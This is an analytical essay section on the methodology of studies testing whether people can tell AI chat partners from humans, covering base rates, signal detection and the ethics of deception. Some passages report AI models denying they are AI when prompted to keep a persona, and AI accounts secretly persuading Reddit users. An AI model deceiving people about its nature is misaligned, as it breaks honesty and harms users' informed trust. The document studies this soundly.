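Jones and Bergen's criterion for passing relies on a null result, and in their 2023 paper they mention the standard objection that researchers who found nothing may not have looked hard enough. They address this by including ELIZA. Under the preregistered rule in their 2024 test, GPT-4 could pass only if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50% and its own was not. They argue that detecting ELIZA shows the design is sensitive enough, in principle, to find differences between humans and machines.

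Passing the ELIZA check shows that the judges understood the task and that at least some of them were trying. But it shows only that the study can detect differences as large as the one between ELIZA and a human. Judges in the five-minute three-party games identified the human 77% of the time against ELIZA, and about 25 games are enough to detect an accuracy that high with 80% power. Detecting an accuracy of 55% takes about thirty times as many games. A study can therefore pass the ELIZA check easily and still have almost no chance of detecting a small difference.

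The check also doesn't rule out a lot of guessing. If 46% of judges guessed at random and the rest identified ELIZA every time, overall accuracy would be 77%. The same amount of guessing would hide much of the attentive judges' ability against a better AI, because if those judges were right 60% of the time, the whole group would score only 55%.

Recognising ELIZA may require a different skill from recognising a language model. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPTZero was the most accurate judge overall but identified the human only 59% of the time when the AI was ELIZA. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified the human every time when the AI was ELIZA, but only 59% and 58% of the time when it was a model with a persona prompt.

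A better check would use an AI that judges are known to detect only slightly more often than chance, with enough games to find that difference. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt could work, since students identified the human 72% of the time against it and Prolific workers probably had some ability too. The Prolific study found above-chance accuracy against ELIZA but not against this model, which suggests that its sample was too small to show differences of that size.

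### Bayesian intervals, preregistration and the best prompt

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible accuracy and updates those probabilities with the data. It can then give an interval that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, such as the 44% to 63% that Jones and Bergen report for GPT-4's pass rate in 2024. The interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, which "not significantly different from 50%" does not. A Bayesian analysis doesn't make up for a small sample, though, and unless the starting probabilities are very informative, its interval will be about as wide as an ordinary confidence interval.

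Bayesian analysis can also be used to calculate the probability that judges' accuracy is close to chance. Suppose every accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the Finnish study. After 17 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones, the probability that the true accuracy is within 5 points of 50% is about 44%, up from 10%. The probability that it is within 10 points is about 76%, up from 20%. So the study provides some evidence that judges are near chance, but not enough to be confident of it. Different starting probabilities would give different results.

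Preregistration helps prevent researchers from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the results, for example by deciding only then whether 30%, 50% or the human pass rate should count as passing. But a preregistered criterion can still be weak, as the Finnish study shows. Its criterion would have been much more demanding if it had included a margin and enough games to test that margin.

Neither method accounts for the choice of prompt. In their 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings. GPT-4's pass rates ranged from 6% to 50%, and the software gave more games to the versions that were doing well. The best prompt had a pass rate of 50%, but only 30% when the researchers made the model's word choice slightly less random.

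Picking the best of many versions also favours lucky ones. If 45 prompts all had a true pass rate of 40% and each played 20 games, the best would score about 64% on average. Testing the winner again on new judges removes this advantage. Jones and Bergen did that in 2024 with a slightly adapted prompt, and the pass rate didn't fall.

Even in a new test, though, the best prompt is still not a typical one. Its result is suitable for estimating what a determined deceiver could achieve, because the deceiver can also try many prompts and keep the best, but not for estimating how often people mistake ordinary chatbots for humans.

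Segersven and Henttonen avoided this search by having ChatGPT write its own prompt, so their finding concerns a prompt that nobody had tuned on earlier judges. They made one addition, which told the model to make each answer about as long as the human's. An impostor outside the laboratory wouldn't know how long the human's answers were, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much this instruction helped.

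## How common AI partners are: base rates in the study and in life

Detection studies also differ from ordinary life in how many of the partners are AIs. In a three-party test it is always half, and the judge knows this. When someone chats with a stranger online, the share of AIs among possible partners could be almost anything, and usually nobody tells the person what it is. It helps to keep three shares apart:

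- The *true share*, or base rate, is the proportion of partners who are in fact AIs.
- The *stated share* is what the researchers tell the judges.
- The *assumed share* is what the judges believe, whether or not anyone has told them anything.

In the 2024 two-party test by Jones and Bergen, the partner was a program in 301 of the 402 games, or 75%. The instructions didn't state this share, and many readers would take "either a human or an AI" to mean even odds. Jones and Bergen don't report what the judges assumed. The pass rates imply that judges answered "AI" in about 52% of games, which is consistent with assuming even odds but doesn't prove that they did. Judges were right about 60% of the time, while a judge who knew the true share could have been right 75% of the time by always answering "AI".

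### Why accuracy depends on the mix

Accuracy in a two-party test is a weighted average:

accuracy = b × D + (1 − b) × H

Here b is the true share of partners that are AIs, D is the proportion of AIs that judges correctly identify, and H is the proportion of humans they correctly identify. If D and H differ, changing b changes the accuracy, even with the same judges and the same AI.

The largest detection study, *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), shows how much the base rate matters. It analysed more than 10 million guesses from the first month of the two-minute online game of the same name. Players took turns sending messages of at most 100 characters. The bots ran on several language models and had personas with names, jobs and home towns. Some would leave the chat if a player offended them. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, 60% of games with a bot and 73%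 of games with a human.

Jannai and colleagues don't give the share of bots, but it can be calculated from the three percentages. Solving the formula for b gives (73 − 68) / (73 − 60), or 38%. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 31% to 46%. That seems to conflict with the paper's remark that players knew they were facing an AI "at least half the time". One possible explanation is that a chat between two people produces two guesses, while a chat with a bot produces only one. If 55% of chats involved a bot, only 38% of guesses would be about a bot.

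The 68% therefore describes these players with this mix of bot and human partners. With 5% bots they would have been right 72% of the time, and with 90% bots, 61%. Jannai and colleagues compare their 68% to Turing's 70% forecast. If fewer than 23% of the partners had been bots, the same players would have been right more than 70% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues cite the 68% and the 60% but not the 73%, which a reader needs to work out the mix.

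The share of bots among partners can determine which group of judges is more accurate overall. Jannai and colleagues found that very polite players recognised 80.9% of humans but only 52.2% of bots, while rude or vulgar players recognised 76.2% of humans and 63.6% of bots. By the formula, polite players are more accurate than rude ones only when fewer than 29% of partners are bots.

At the extreme, every partner is an AI, as in one of the two tests compared in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*. That test lasted two minutes and had one chat window, while the other lasted five minutes and had two. The paper reports that participants' accuracy against an AI with a persona prompt was 44% with one window and 71% with two, and attributes the improvement to the richer test. But because the one-window test had no human partners, its 44% is only D, the share of AIs recognised, and someone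 who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. The 71% corresponds to a d′ of 0.78. Judges with that ability would recognise 44% of AIs in the one-window test if they leaned moderately towards "human", with a criterion of −0.54. That leaning could therefore explain the entire difference. Including some human partners in the one-window test would have made it possible to check.

### What a verdict is worth

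Someone who has just decided that a stranger is an AI needs to know how likely that verdict is to be right. This isn't the same as D, the chance that a judge recognises an AI, because "AI" verdicts also include mistaken ones about humans. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

chance that an "AI" verdict is right = b × D / [b × D + (1 − b) × (1 − H)]

The judges in the 2024 test correctly identified 67% of humans and 46% of GPT-4 partners. Suppose they judge 1,000 partners on a website where 5% are AIs as convincing as GPT-4 was. At the same rates, they would label 23 of the 50 AIs and about 314 of the 950 humans as AI, so only about 7% of the partners they labelled as AI would be AIs.

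The same judges' verdicts are worth much more, or less, with other mixes:

| Share of AIs | Accuracy | "AI" verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 7% | 96% |
| 50% | 56.5% | 58% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 93% | 12% |

When 5% of partners are AIs, wrong "AI" verdicts outnumber correct ones because there are 19 humans for every AI. Even a judge who seldom mistakes a human for an AI has far more chances to make that mistake than to correctly identify an AI. "Human" verdicts are correct 96% of the time, but this is only slightly higher than the share of partners who are human, which is 95%.

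Bayes' rule is easier to apply with odds. An "AI" verdict from these judges multiplies the odds that the partner is an AI by D / (1 − H), which is 0.46 / 0.33, or about 1.4. On the website in the example, the verdict only raises the odds from 1:19 to 1.4:19. It would have to multiply them by at least 19 for "AI" verdicts there to be right at least half the time. The verdicts of the five expert readers in the study by Russell and colleagues multiply the odds by close to 19, so about half of their "AI" verdicts would be right if 5% of articles came from an AI.

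In *Human or Not?*, players mistook very polite people for bots 31% of the time and rude people only 13% of the time. If AIs are rare, nearly all suspicions that a partner is an AI are wrong, and they fall mainly on people whose manners resemble a chatbot's.

### Where a rational judge would put the cut-off

A judge can reduce false accusations by moving the criterion, c, towards "human". Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the best position is

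c = [ln(b / (1 − b)) + ln(cost of missing an AI / cost of accusing a human)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half the partners are AIs and both mistakes cost the same, c is 0 and the judge should lean neither way. As AIs become rarer, c becomes more negative.

A judge with a d′ of 2 would be far better than the judges in the typed tests of GPT-4. If 5% of partners are AIs and this judge uses the neutral cut-off, the judge catches 84% of AIs but also accuses 16% of humans, so only 22% of the accusations are right. If missing an AI and accusing a human are equally bad, the best value of c is −1.47. With that cut-off, the judge accuses fewer than 1% of humans and 71% of the accusations are right, but the judge catches only 32% of AIs.

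For judges with the 2024 ability (a d′ of 0.34), the best value of c is about −8.7, which in practice means calling everyone human, because no conversation would provide strong enough evidence to outweigh the rarity of AIs. If missing an AI is 19 times as bad as wrongly calling a human an AI, the two logarithms cancel and the neutral cut-off is again best, despite the false accusations it produces. Someone about to transfer money to a stranger may reasonably accept those accusations, but a forum moderator deciding whom to ban probably shouldn't.

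However, the judge can only use the share they assume. A person who believes that half of all accounts are bots, when the true share is 5%, will use the neutral cut-off and accuse many people of being bots. They may then see each accusation as further proof that bots are common.

### What people do when targets are rare

Most of the evidence on whether people move their cut-off as the theory recommends comes from other tasks. One is visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding, by Wolfe and colleagues, that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

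*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, measured against the variation between people, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices in this pattern. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size may be exaggerated, because shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data.

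Caruso and colleagues found bigger shifts when people were told after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because people learn from this feedback how rare the targets are. They also describe experiments on road hazards and on cancer cells in which the shift disappeared without feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and as one category becomes rarer, people start to include borderline cases that they would previously have left out.

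People seldom get feedback in online conversations. So when AIs are rare, someone who suspects strangers of being bots might not become more trusting, and might even start to mistake people who write a little stiffly for AIs. The experiments with feedback on every trial are therefore a poor guide to how people will behave online.

The closest evidence on AI-generated material comes from video. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva showed people silent 12-second clips of faces and asked whether each was real or a deepfake, a video altered by AI. When half the clips were fake, people caught 73.3% of the fakes. When a fifth were fake, another group caught 54.8%. The second group was substantially more inclined to answer "real" (a shift in criterion), but its ability to tell real clips from fakes (its sensitivity) was not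 significantly different.

Josephs and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which typically used many fakes, overestimated how well people detect them. That is true of the share of fakes caught, but overall accuracy was probably higher when fakes were rare. In the even mix, people wrongly called 28% of the real clips fake. If their sensitivity stayed the same, that figure fell to about 13% when fakes were rare, and their accuracy rose from 73% to about 80%. On the same assumption, they moved their cut-off in the right direction, but only by about 0.5 standard deviations, even though they received feedback after every clip. The formula gives a shift of about 1.1 if both mistakes are equally bad.

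Detecting phishing emails is a different task from detecting chatbots, but both involve an opponent who is trying to deceive. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, where each person received only three. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. Similarly, a website that removes most of its AI accounts might make its users worse at detecting those that remain.

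The mix of AI and human partners can also affect people's ability to tell them apart if it changes how much they learn. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* that more frequent phishing emails during training made people more sensitive to them, which in turn affected their response bias. A trainee who sees one phishing email in a hundred gets little practice at recognising them.

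Researchers have a practical reason for including a far higher proportion of AIs or attacks than people meet in life. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a phishing study, used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine emails. It acknowledges that most people receive far fewer fraudulent emails than genuine ones, but notes that a realistic ratio would require participants to assess many more messages. The problem is worse for conversations. If 5% of partners were AIs, researchers would need 2,000 games to collect 100 with an AI, or about 167 hours of five-minute chats.

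### The same problem in lie detection

Researchers who study lies have argued about base rates for longer. People tend to believe what others tell them, so they recognise true statements more often than lies. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, explains this by proposing that people normally assume others are honest without considering the alternative, and begin to doubt only when something makes them suspicious. Judges in most two-party tests similarly lean towards "human", although they had been told to consider that their partner might be an AI.

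In a model by Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park, as Levine summarises it, overall accuracy is the accuracy for truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy for lies times the share of lies. This is the formula given above for AI partners, with truths in place of humans and lies in place of AIs. If people tend to believe messages, their overall accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of honest messages grows.

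Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested this in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. They varied the share of lies in an interactive task, and each time accuracy changed linearly with that share, as predicted, with an average correlation of 0.61. The result held for people who took part in the interaction and people who only watched, and for strangers and people who already knew each other.

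Judee Burgoon, who defends a rival account called interpersonal deception theory, rejects these conclusions in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*. She objects that the model describes accuracy without explaining it, and that Levine and colleagues misrepresent the rival theory and misunderstand interactive deception when they apply the model to it. Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, reply that the real disagreement is whether people are sensitive to others' honesty and whether interaction changes this. They argue that the data repeatedly show people are insensitive to it, with or without interaction, and they use Burgoon's own data as evidence.

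Burgoon is right that the formula explains nothing by itself, since it holds for any judges at any given mix. But the straight line is an empirical finding, because it requires the two recognition rates to stay roughly constant as the mix changes. People who knew the mix and adjusted their cut-off rationally would produce a U-shaped curve, doing worst when truths and lies were equally common and very well at either extreme, where they could give the more common answer. The straight line suggests that people in these experiments adjusted little, if at all.

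The recognition rates in two-party tests of AI may behave in the same way, depending on what judges know. A judge who plays one game and isn't told the true share of AI partners can't discover it, so changing that share alone can't move the cut-off and will change accuracy exactly as the formula predicts. Changing the stated share could move the cut-off even if the true share stays the same. *Represented but misread* changes the stated share for language models. A study of human judges could vary the two shares separately and ask each judge afterwards what share they had assumed.

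If people keep leaning towards "human", they will judge partners less accurately as AIs become more common, even if the AIs don't improve.

### Estimating the share in real settings

The 5% used above is only an illustration. Anyone estimating the real share has to specify whether they are counting AI accounts or conversations with AIs, because the two shares can differ widely. Suppose 1% of a website's accounts are AIs, and each holds 20 times as many conversations as a typical person. If conversations are paired at random, about 17% of the conversations people have there are with an AI. An estimate also needs a rule for counting people who let a chatbot write some of their replies.

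A greater difficulty is that measuring the share requires somebody to tell AIs from humans. On the website where 5% of partners are AIs, the 2024 judges would answer "AI" 34% of the time, so simply counting their verdicts would make AIs look almost seven times as common as they are. An analyst who knows the judges' recognition rates can correct for this:

true share = (share called "AI" − share of humans called "AI") / (D − share of humans called "AI")

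With the exact figures, the correction returns 5%, but it is sensitive to small errors in them. If the analyst believes that judges call 31% of humans "AI" instead of 33%, the estimate becomes 18%. If the analyst believes the figure is 35%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible.

A better detector reduces the error but doesn't remove it. One that matches the five expert readers, catching 92.7% of AIs and wrongly flagging 5% of humans, would flag 9.4% of accounts on this website. An analyst whose figure for the false-flag rate was off by two percentage points would estimate that about 3% or 7% of accounts are AIs, depending on the direction of the mistake. The detection rate is even harder to establish, because the AIs on the site that nobody has caught may be much more convincing than those in the test. Counts of removed accounts also miss these AIs, and they include any people the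 website removed by mistake.

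## Whether the judge was warned

Someone chatting with a stranger online usually isn't wondering whether the stranger is an AI, while a judge in a detection study thinks about little else. What researchers say beforehand puts people in one of three states:

- *Told to detect.* The person's task is to decide whether the partner is human or AI, as in all of Jones and Bergen's tests.
- *Told that AI may be present.* The person knows that a partner could be an AI but has something else to do, such as solving a problem or getting help.
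- *Told nothing.* Nobody mentions AI until the conversation is over.

Many experiments on unwarned people tell them that their partner is human, which probably makes them less suspicious than saying nothing would. People who are told nothing may still consider that their partner could be an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed 503 adults chosen to represent the UK population, and 301 recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI.

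### What a warning can change

A warning can move the cut-off, so that people answer "AI" more readily about everyone. It can also raise sensitivity, because people pay closer attention and ask more revealing questions. The invented figures below show the difference between these two effects. Without a warning, the people in this example would judge 10% of humans and 17% of AIs to be AI.

| Effect of the warning | "AI" to humans | "AI" to AIs | d′ |
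|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Only the cut-off moves | 33% | 46% | 0.34 |
| Only sensitivity rises | 10% | 39% | 1 |
| Both | 33% | 71% | 1 |

In a study with only AI partners, the second and third rows would both look like better detection. But in the second row, the warning hasn't helped people tell AIs from humans, and they now mistake three times as many humans for AIs. To separate better detection from greater suspicion, researchers have to warn a random half of the participants, pair both halves with humans and AIs, and ask everyone the same question afterwards. None of the experiments described below does all of this.

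Transcripts could show why sensitivity rose. If warned people draw out more revealing answers, new readers who know nothing about the warning should also do better with those transcripts. If the new readers don't do better, it is more likely that the warned people paid closer attention.

### Are laboratory figures a lower limit?

Jones and Bergen write that their 2024 results "likely set a lower bound on the potential for deception" in more natural settings, where people may not be alert to it. By this argument, if 54% of people who were looking for an AI took GPT-4 for a human, at least 54% of people who weren't looking would do the same.

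One of the argument's two premises is that people catch fewer AIs when they haven't been warned. This is plausible and fits truth-default theory, which holds that people start to doubt others only when something prompts them to. The premise could be true even if unwarned people are just as good at telling humans from AIs, because they might need stronger evidence before they call a partner an AI.

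The other premise, that nothing else in ordinary life makes AIs easier to catch, is doubtful. People often know the person they are writing to, so an impostor has to match that person's memories and habits. They can also check by phoning the person or asking a mutual friend. Most AIs they meet have no persona prompt, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt won only 21% of its three-party games. People can also stop replying, which participants in an experiment have agreed not to do.

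These protections are weaker against someone who sets out to deceive. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online to defraud them. Among the 34 insiders they asked about AI, using synthetic faces and voices was routine, including in brief video calls to "verify" a false identity. The researchers also gave three commercial models a persona and one line telling them not to reveal that they were AIs. They then asked each model five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and no model ever admitted to being an AI.

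The lower-limit argument therefore holds for a stranger who meets the same AI in the same kind of chat and has no way to check. But across all people who deal with an AI, 54% could be too high or too low.

### Exam answers and forum comments

The two best-known studies of unwarned people used written texts, not conversations. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues used 33 invented student accounts at the University of Reading to hand in 63 submissions by GPT-4 for five take-home psychology exams (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers, who also had 1,134 submissions from real students, didn't know about the experiment. They flagged four of the 63 for poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in two of the four.

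The markers missed 94% of the AI submissions, even though Scarfe and colleagues had barely edited them. But measuring the markers' ability also requires the share of real submissions they flagged, which Scarfe and colleagues don't report. If the markers also flagged 6% of real submissions, their d′ was 0, and if they flagged 1%, it was about 0.8. Even if we knew that share, it would be hard to interpret, because some of the real students had probably used AI too.

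Markers also need more than a suspicion to flag a submission, since a flag can start a misconduct case against the student. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, asked people whether a human or an AI had written short questionnaire answers, and the participants were right 76% of the time. An unbiased judge with that accuracy has a d′ of 1.41. Markers with the same ability would flag only 6% of AI submissions if they were cautious enough to accuse two of the 1,134 real student submissions. The gap between 76% and 6% could therefore come entirely from how sure markers must be before they flag a submission, although the texts and the readers also differed.

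The Reading markers also had some reason to be on their guard. Their department's guidance told them to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", ChatGPT was constantly in the news, and some of them had given it exam questions for comparison.

The second study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The researchers delayed comments by about 15 minutes on average and read each one before posting it. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), states that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments.

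This evidence covers only accusations, and a user who suspected a bot could have ignored the comment or complained privately to the moderators. The summary also gives no figure for how often users accuse human commenters of being AIs. If they almost never accuse anyone, their silence about these accounts reveals little about whether they could tell the difference.

### Conversations with people who expected a human

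Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 had people talk with an AI disguised as a human and recorded their doubts only afterwards. Most studied persuasion or friendship and treated suspicion as a reason to exclude a participant.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with people over two rounds of messages about a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held. They told some participants that the partner was an "expert", without saying whether that meant a person. In response to an open question at the end, 45% of this group wrote about the partner as a human and 21% suspected an AI. The other 34% wrote too little to classify, so the share who suspected an AI could be anywhere from 21% to 55%. This group also had a higher dropout rate than the group that knew it was talking to an AI (47.5% against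 42.7%), and some of those who dropped out may have done so because they realized the partner was an AI.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) made a greater effort to disguise the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.0 debated theories about COVID-19 for three rounds while posing as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Its replies were delayed and contained occasional spelling mistakes, and the experiment ran only during office hours. The researchers still excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The paper's statistics imply that about 182 people stayed in this group, so roughly a third had doubts.

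At the other extreme, only 6 of 359 students voiced doubts in an experiment reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). The conversation was simulated. Participants answered a fixed series of questions and read a partner's answers, which a person or an AI had written in advance to the same questions. They couldn't ask any questions of their own. The six doubted that the exchange was live, which was correct whether a person or an AI had written the answers.

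Gressel and colleagues told 22 people that they would exchange messages with two people for a week, though one of the two was an AI. Some had brief doubts about the AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One participant asked the partner outright about using AI and accepted the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects.

In the two persuasion experiments, about a third of the people whose views are known suspected they were talking to an AI. The judges in 2024, who had been warned, identified GPT-4 more often, in 46% of games, as expected from the lower-limit argument. But the AIs, tasks and questions all differed. Neither persuasion experiment included real human partners, so nobody knows how many participants would have doubted a real expert or journalist.

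### How the question changes the answer

The share of people counted as suspecting an AI depends heavily on how they could express that suspicion. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 92 people who had chatted with a program called HeartBot said whether it was a human or an artificial agent, and 66% chose the artificial agent. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people said whether their debate opponent was a human or an AI. They recognised the AI about three times in four, but also mistook 48% of human opponents for AIs.

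| Study | How people expressed suspicion | AIs suspected | Humans suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Unprompted public remarks | None reported | No figure |
| Scarfe and colleagues | Misconduct flags | 6% | No figure |
| Boissin and colleagues | Open question at the end | 21% (34% unclear) | No figure |
| Ballot and colleagues | Doubts found in a review of participants | About 32% | No figure |
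| Yan and colleagues | "Human", "AI" or "not sure" | 32% | 28% |
| *Message Humanness* | "Human" or "artificial agent" | 66% | No figure |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | "Human" or "AI" | About 75% | 48% |

The more directly researchers ask, the more suspicion they find. The studies differ in many other ways, but the last column suggests that the question itself is partly responsible. Alone, Yan and colleagues' 32% would suggest that unwarned people had detected about a third of the AIs. The debaters could tell the partners apart to some extent (d′ = 0.72) and leaned towards "AI" (c = +0.31), whereas the judges of 2024 leaned towards "human".

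People who are asked "Did you suspect that your partner was an AI?" learn from the question that there was something to suspect. They search their memory and find odd moments that they had explained away at the time. Saying yes has no downside for them and keeps them from looking gullible.

After the week of messages, Gressel and colleagues told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly picked out which. The researchers attribute this result to the same kind of hindsight. Hindsight can't easily explain why participants chose the right partner, though it could explain why people say they had known all along. If the two partners had seemed alike, about 11 of the 22 would have guessed correctly. The result corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, so the messages contained plenty of information for telling the partners apart, which participants hadn't used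 because they weren't looking for an AI. The 20 out of 22 measures how well people can tell the partners apart once they know that one is an AI. The passing doubts during the week are better evidence of what participants suspected before they were told.

Asking people directly is an imperfect measure even when they have been given the answer. The 1,060 participants in *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) were told from the start that their chat partner was an AI. When asked afterwards what they believed it was, 90% chose an AI, 8% couldn't say and 2% chose a human.

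### Measuring suspicion without causing it

The least intrusive measure is what people write unprompted during the conversation, such as "are you a bot?". It misses everyone who suspects an AI and keeps quiet, so it gives a minimum for how many people are suspicious.

Researchers can learn more by starting with open questions and gradually getting more specific. They might ask how the conversation went, then whether anything about the partner seemed unusual, then who or what the participant thought the partner was, and only at the end whether it was a human or an AI. Participants shouldn't be able to change earlier answers. Mentioning AI in reply to the first question is much stronger evidence of suspicion than choosing "AI" from two options at the end.

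The order of questions matters because an early question can suggest an answer to later ones. *The Social Learning-Generosity (SL-Gen) Task* first asked 553 players of a trust game a specific question, whether they believed they were playing with past research participants "or something else". On a scale from −10 to 10, the average answer was −1.1, slightly on the side of disbelief. Those who had believed something else then got an optional open question. However, only 10.5% of the sample named AI or bots there, and 62% gave no sign of having doubted the instructions.

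Combining measures also helps. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, the researchers' coding of open answers correlated at 0.69 with answers to a direct question about whether the coach was an AI. The two measures therefore shared only about half of their variation, and using either one alone would have missed a good deal. The study combined them with a question about whether the coach was human to build two indices, one for belief that the coach was an AI and one for belief that it was human.

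Finally, participants who learn the truth may tell others who haven't yet taken part, so Kleinert and colleagues waited until two weeks after data collection ended to explain the deception by email. Because data collection ran from early March to mid-June, the first participants believed a false story for more than three months.

### The ethics of deceiving participants

A study of unwarned people has to hide from them that their conversation partner may be an AI. Gressel and colleagues' ethics board allowed the deception because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging, the question couldn't be answered without deception, and participants would learn the truth as soon as the study ended and could delete their data. The researchers also screened volunteers for distress and monitored the chats. One participant still wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't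 real."

Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies, and they instructed the AI to admit what it was if anyone asked. Both precautions respect participants but can also raise suspicion, because someone who has signed up for deception has a reason to look for it, and someone who asks the AI gets a truthful answer. This may partly explain why a third of their participants had doubts.

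The Reading markers gave no consent, because the university treated the experiment as a check on the quality of its exams. Senior staff approved it, and the university paid for the extra marking. Scarfe and colleagues explained the study to the markers afterwards and report that the markers were supportive.

The Zurich experiment is much harder to defend. A university ethics committee had approved it, but nobody had told the users, the moderators or Reddit, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. The markers at Reading were doing their normal work for an employer that knew about the experiment, whereas the Reddit users were discussing their own opinions. For some of the replies, an AI had also inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and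 politics from earlier posts. Asking the moderators first would not have spoiled the experiment, since they could have kept it secret from the users.

### Suspecting real people

A warning that makes people say "AI" more often will also make them say it about humans. When AIs are rare, most of the partners they suspect will be human.

Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, measured how often people suspect a human of being an AI when nobody has asked them to judge. They searched 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients and human counsellors at an Indian crisis helpline. In 1.5% of the conversations, the client suspected the counsellor was an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Clients tended to become suspicious when counsellors didn't answer their questions, repeated themselves, sounded impersonal or took a long time to reply.

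Clients made these remarks unprompted, so more may have had doubts than voiced them. Some may have been reacting to the messages, labelled as automated, that open many of the helpline's conversations. Those messages may have worked as a mild warning. The data can't show whether clients became more suspicious because they had heard more about AI or because the counsellors' writing changed.

Experiments can measure how such suspicion affects a relationship. Kleinert and colleagues gave people answers written by a human or an AI and labelled each kind as human for some participants and as AI for others. When the answers were labelled as AI, participants wrote shorter replies and felt about a quarter of a standard deviation less close to their partner. The drop in closeness didn't differ significantly between human-written and AI-written answers. A warning that the partner might be an AI would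 probably have a smaller effect, because it is weaker than a label saying the partner is one.

Doubt may also carry over from one partner to the next. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people who had dealt with a bot cooperated less with a human partner afterwards, possibly because they no longer believed the researchers' truthful statement that the second partner was human. To check this, the researchers asked participants at the very end to rate from 1 to 7 how much each partner had seemed "a real person". The difference in ratings of the second partner between people who had first met a bot and people who had first met a human directly measures false suspicion. The same question would work in an experiment that warned half of its participants.

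When the helpline's counsellors assured suspicious clients that they were talking to a human, 55% of the clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on to something else. But the AI that Gressel and colleagues built also denied being an AI, and people believed it. A real person's denial becomes weaker evidence as more AIs do this.

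## How long and how freely the judge can question

A judge who learns nothing from asking "Are you a bot?" can keep talking and look for other evidence. How much the judge finds depends partly on the time limit, but that is only a rough guide because some people type far more than others. Conversations in Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games had a median of 8 messages. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports 14 per conversation in its games, which lasted no more than five minutes. Players in its longer games earned a bonus for correct answers, which may have encouraged them to type more.

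Limits on the time and length of messages also restrict the judge. Players of *Human or Not?* had 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, and Giunti objects that nobody can ask a reasonably complex question within those limits. Jones and Bergen point out that the game also had no separate judge, so players spent part of their two minutes answering questions. Their own games allow 300 characters per message.

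In all of these games, each side has to wait for a reply before writing again. *X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) compared this format with one in which both sides could send several messages in a row, as people do when they text. After ten turns, judges took Claude 3 Sonnet for the human 19% of the time in the strict format and 40% in the freer one. They took GPT-4 for the human 41% and 38% of the time, respectively. In the strict format, Claude's messages averaged 12 words longer than those of the person it was imitating, and in the freer format 1.5 words longer. The two formats also covered different topics, which may explain part of the difference.

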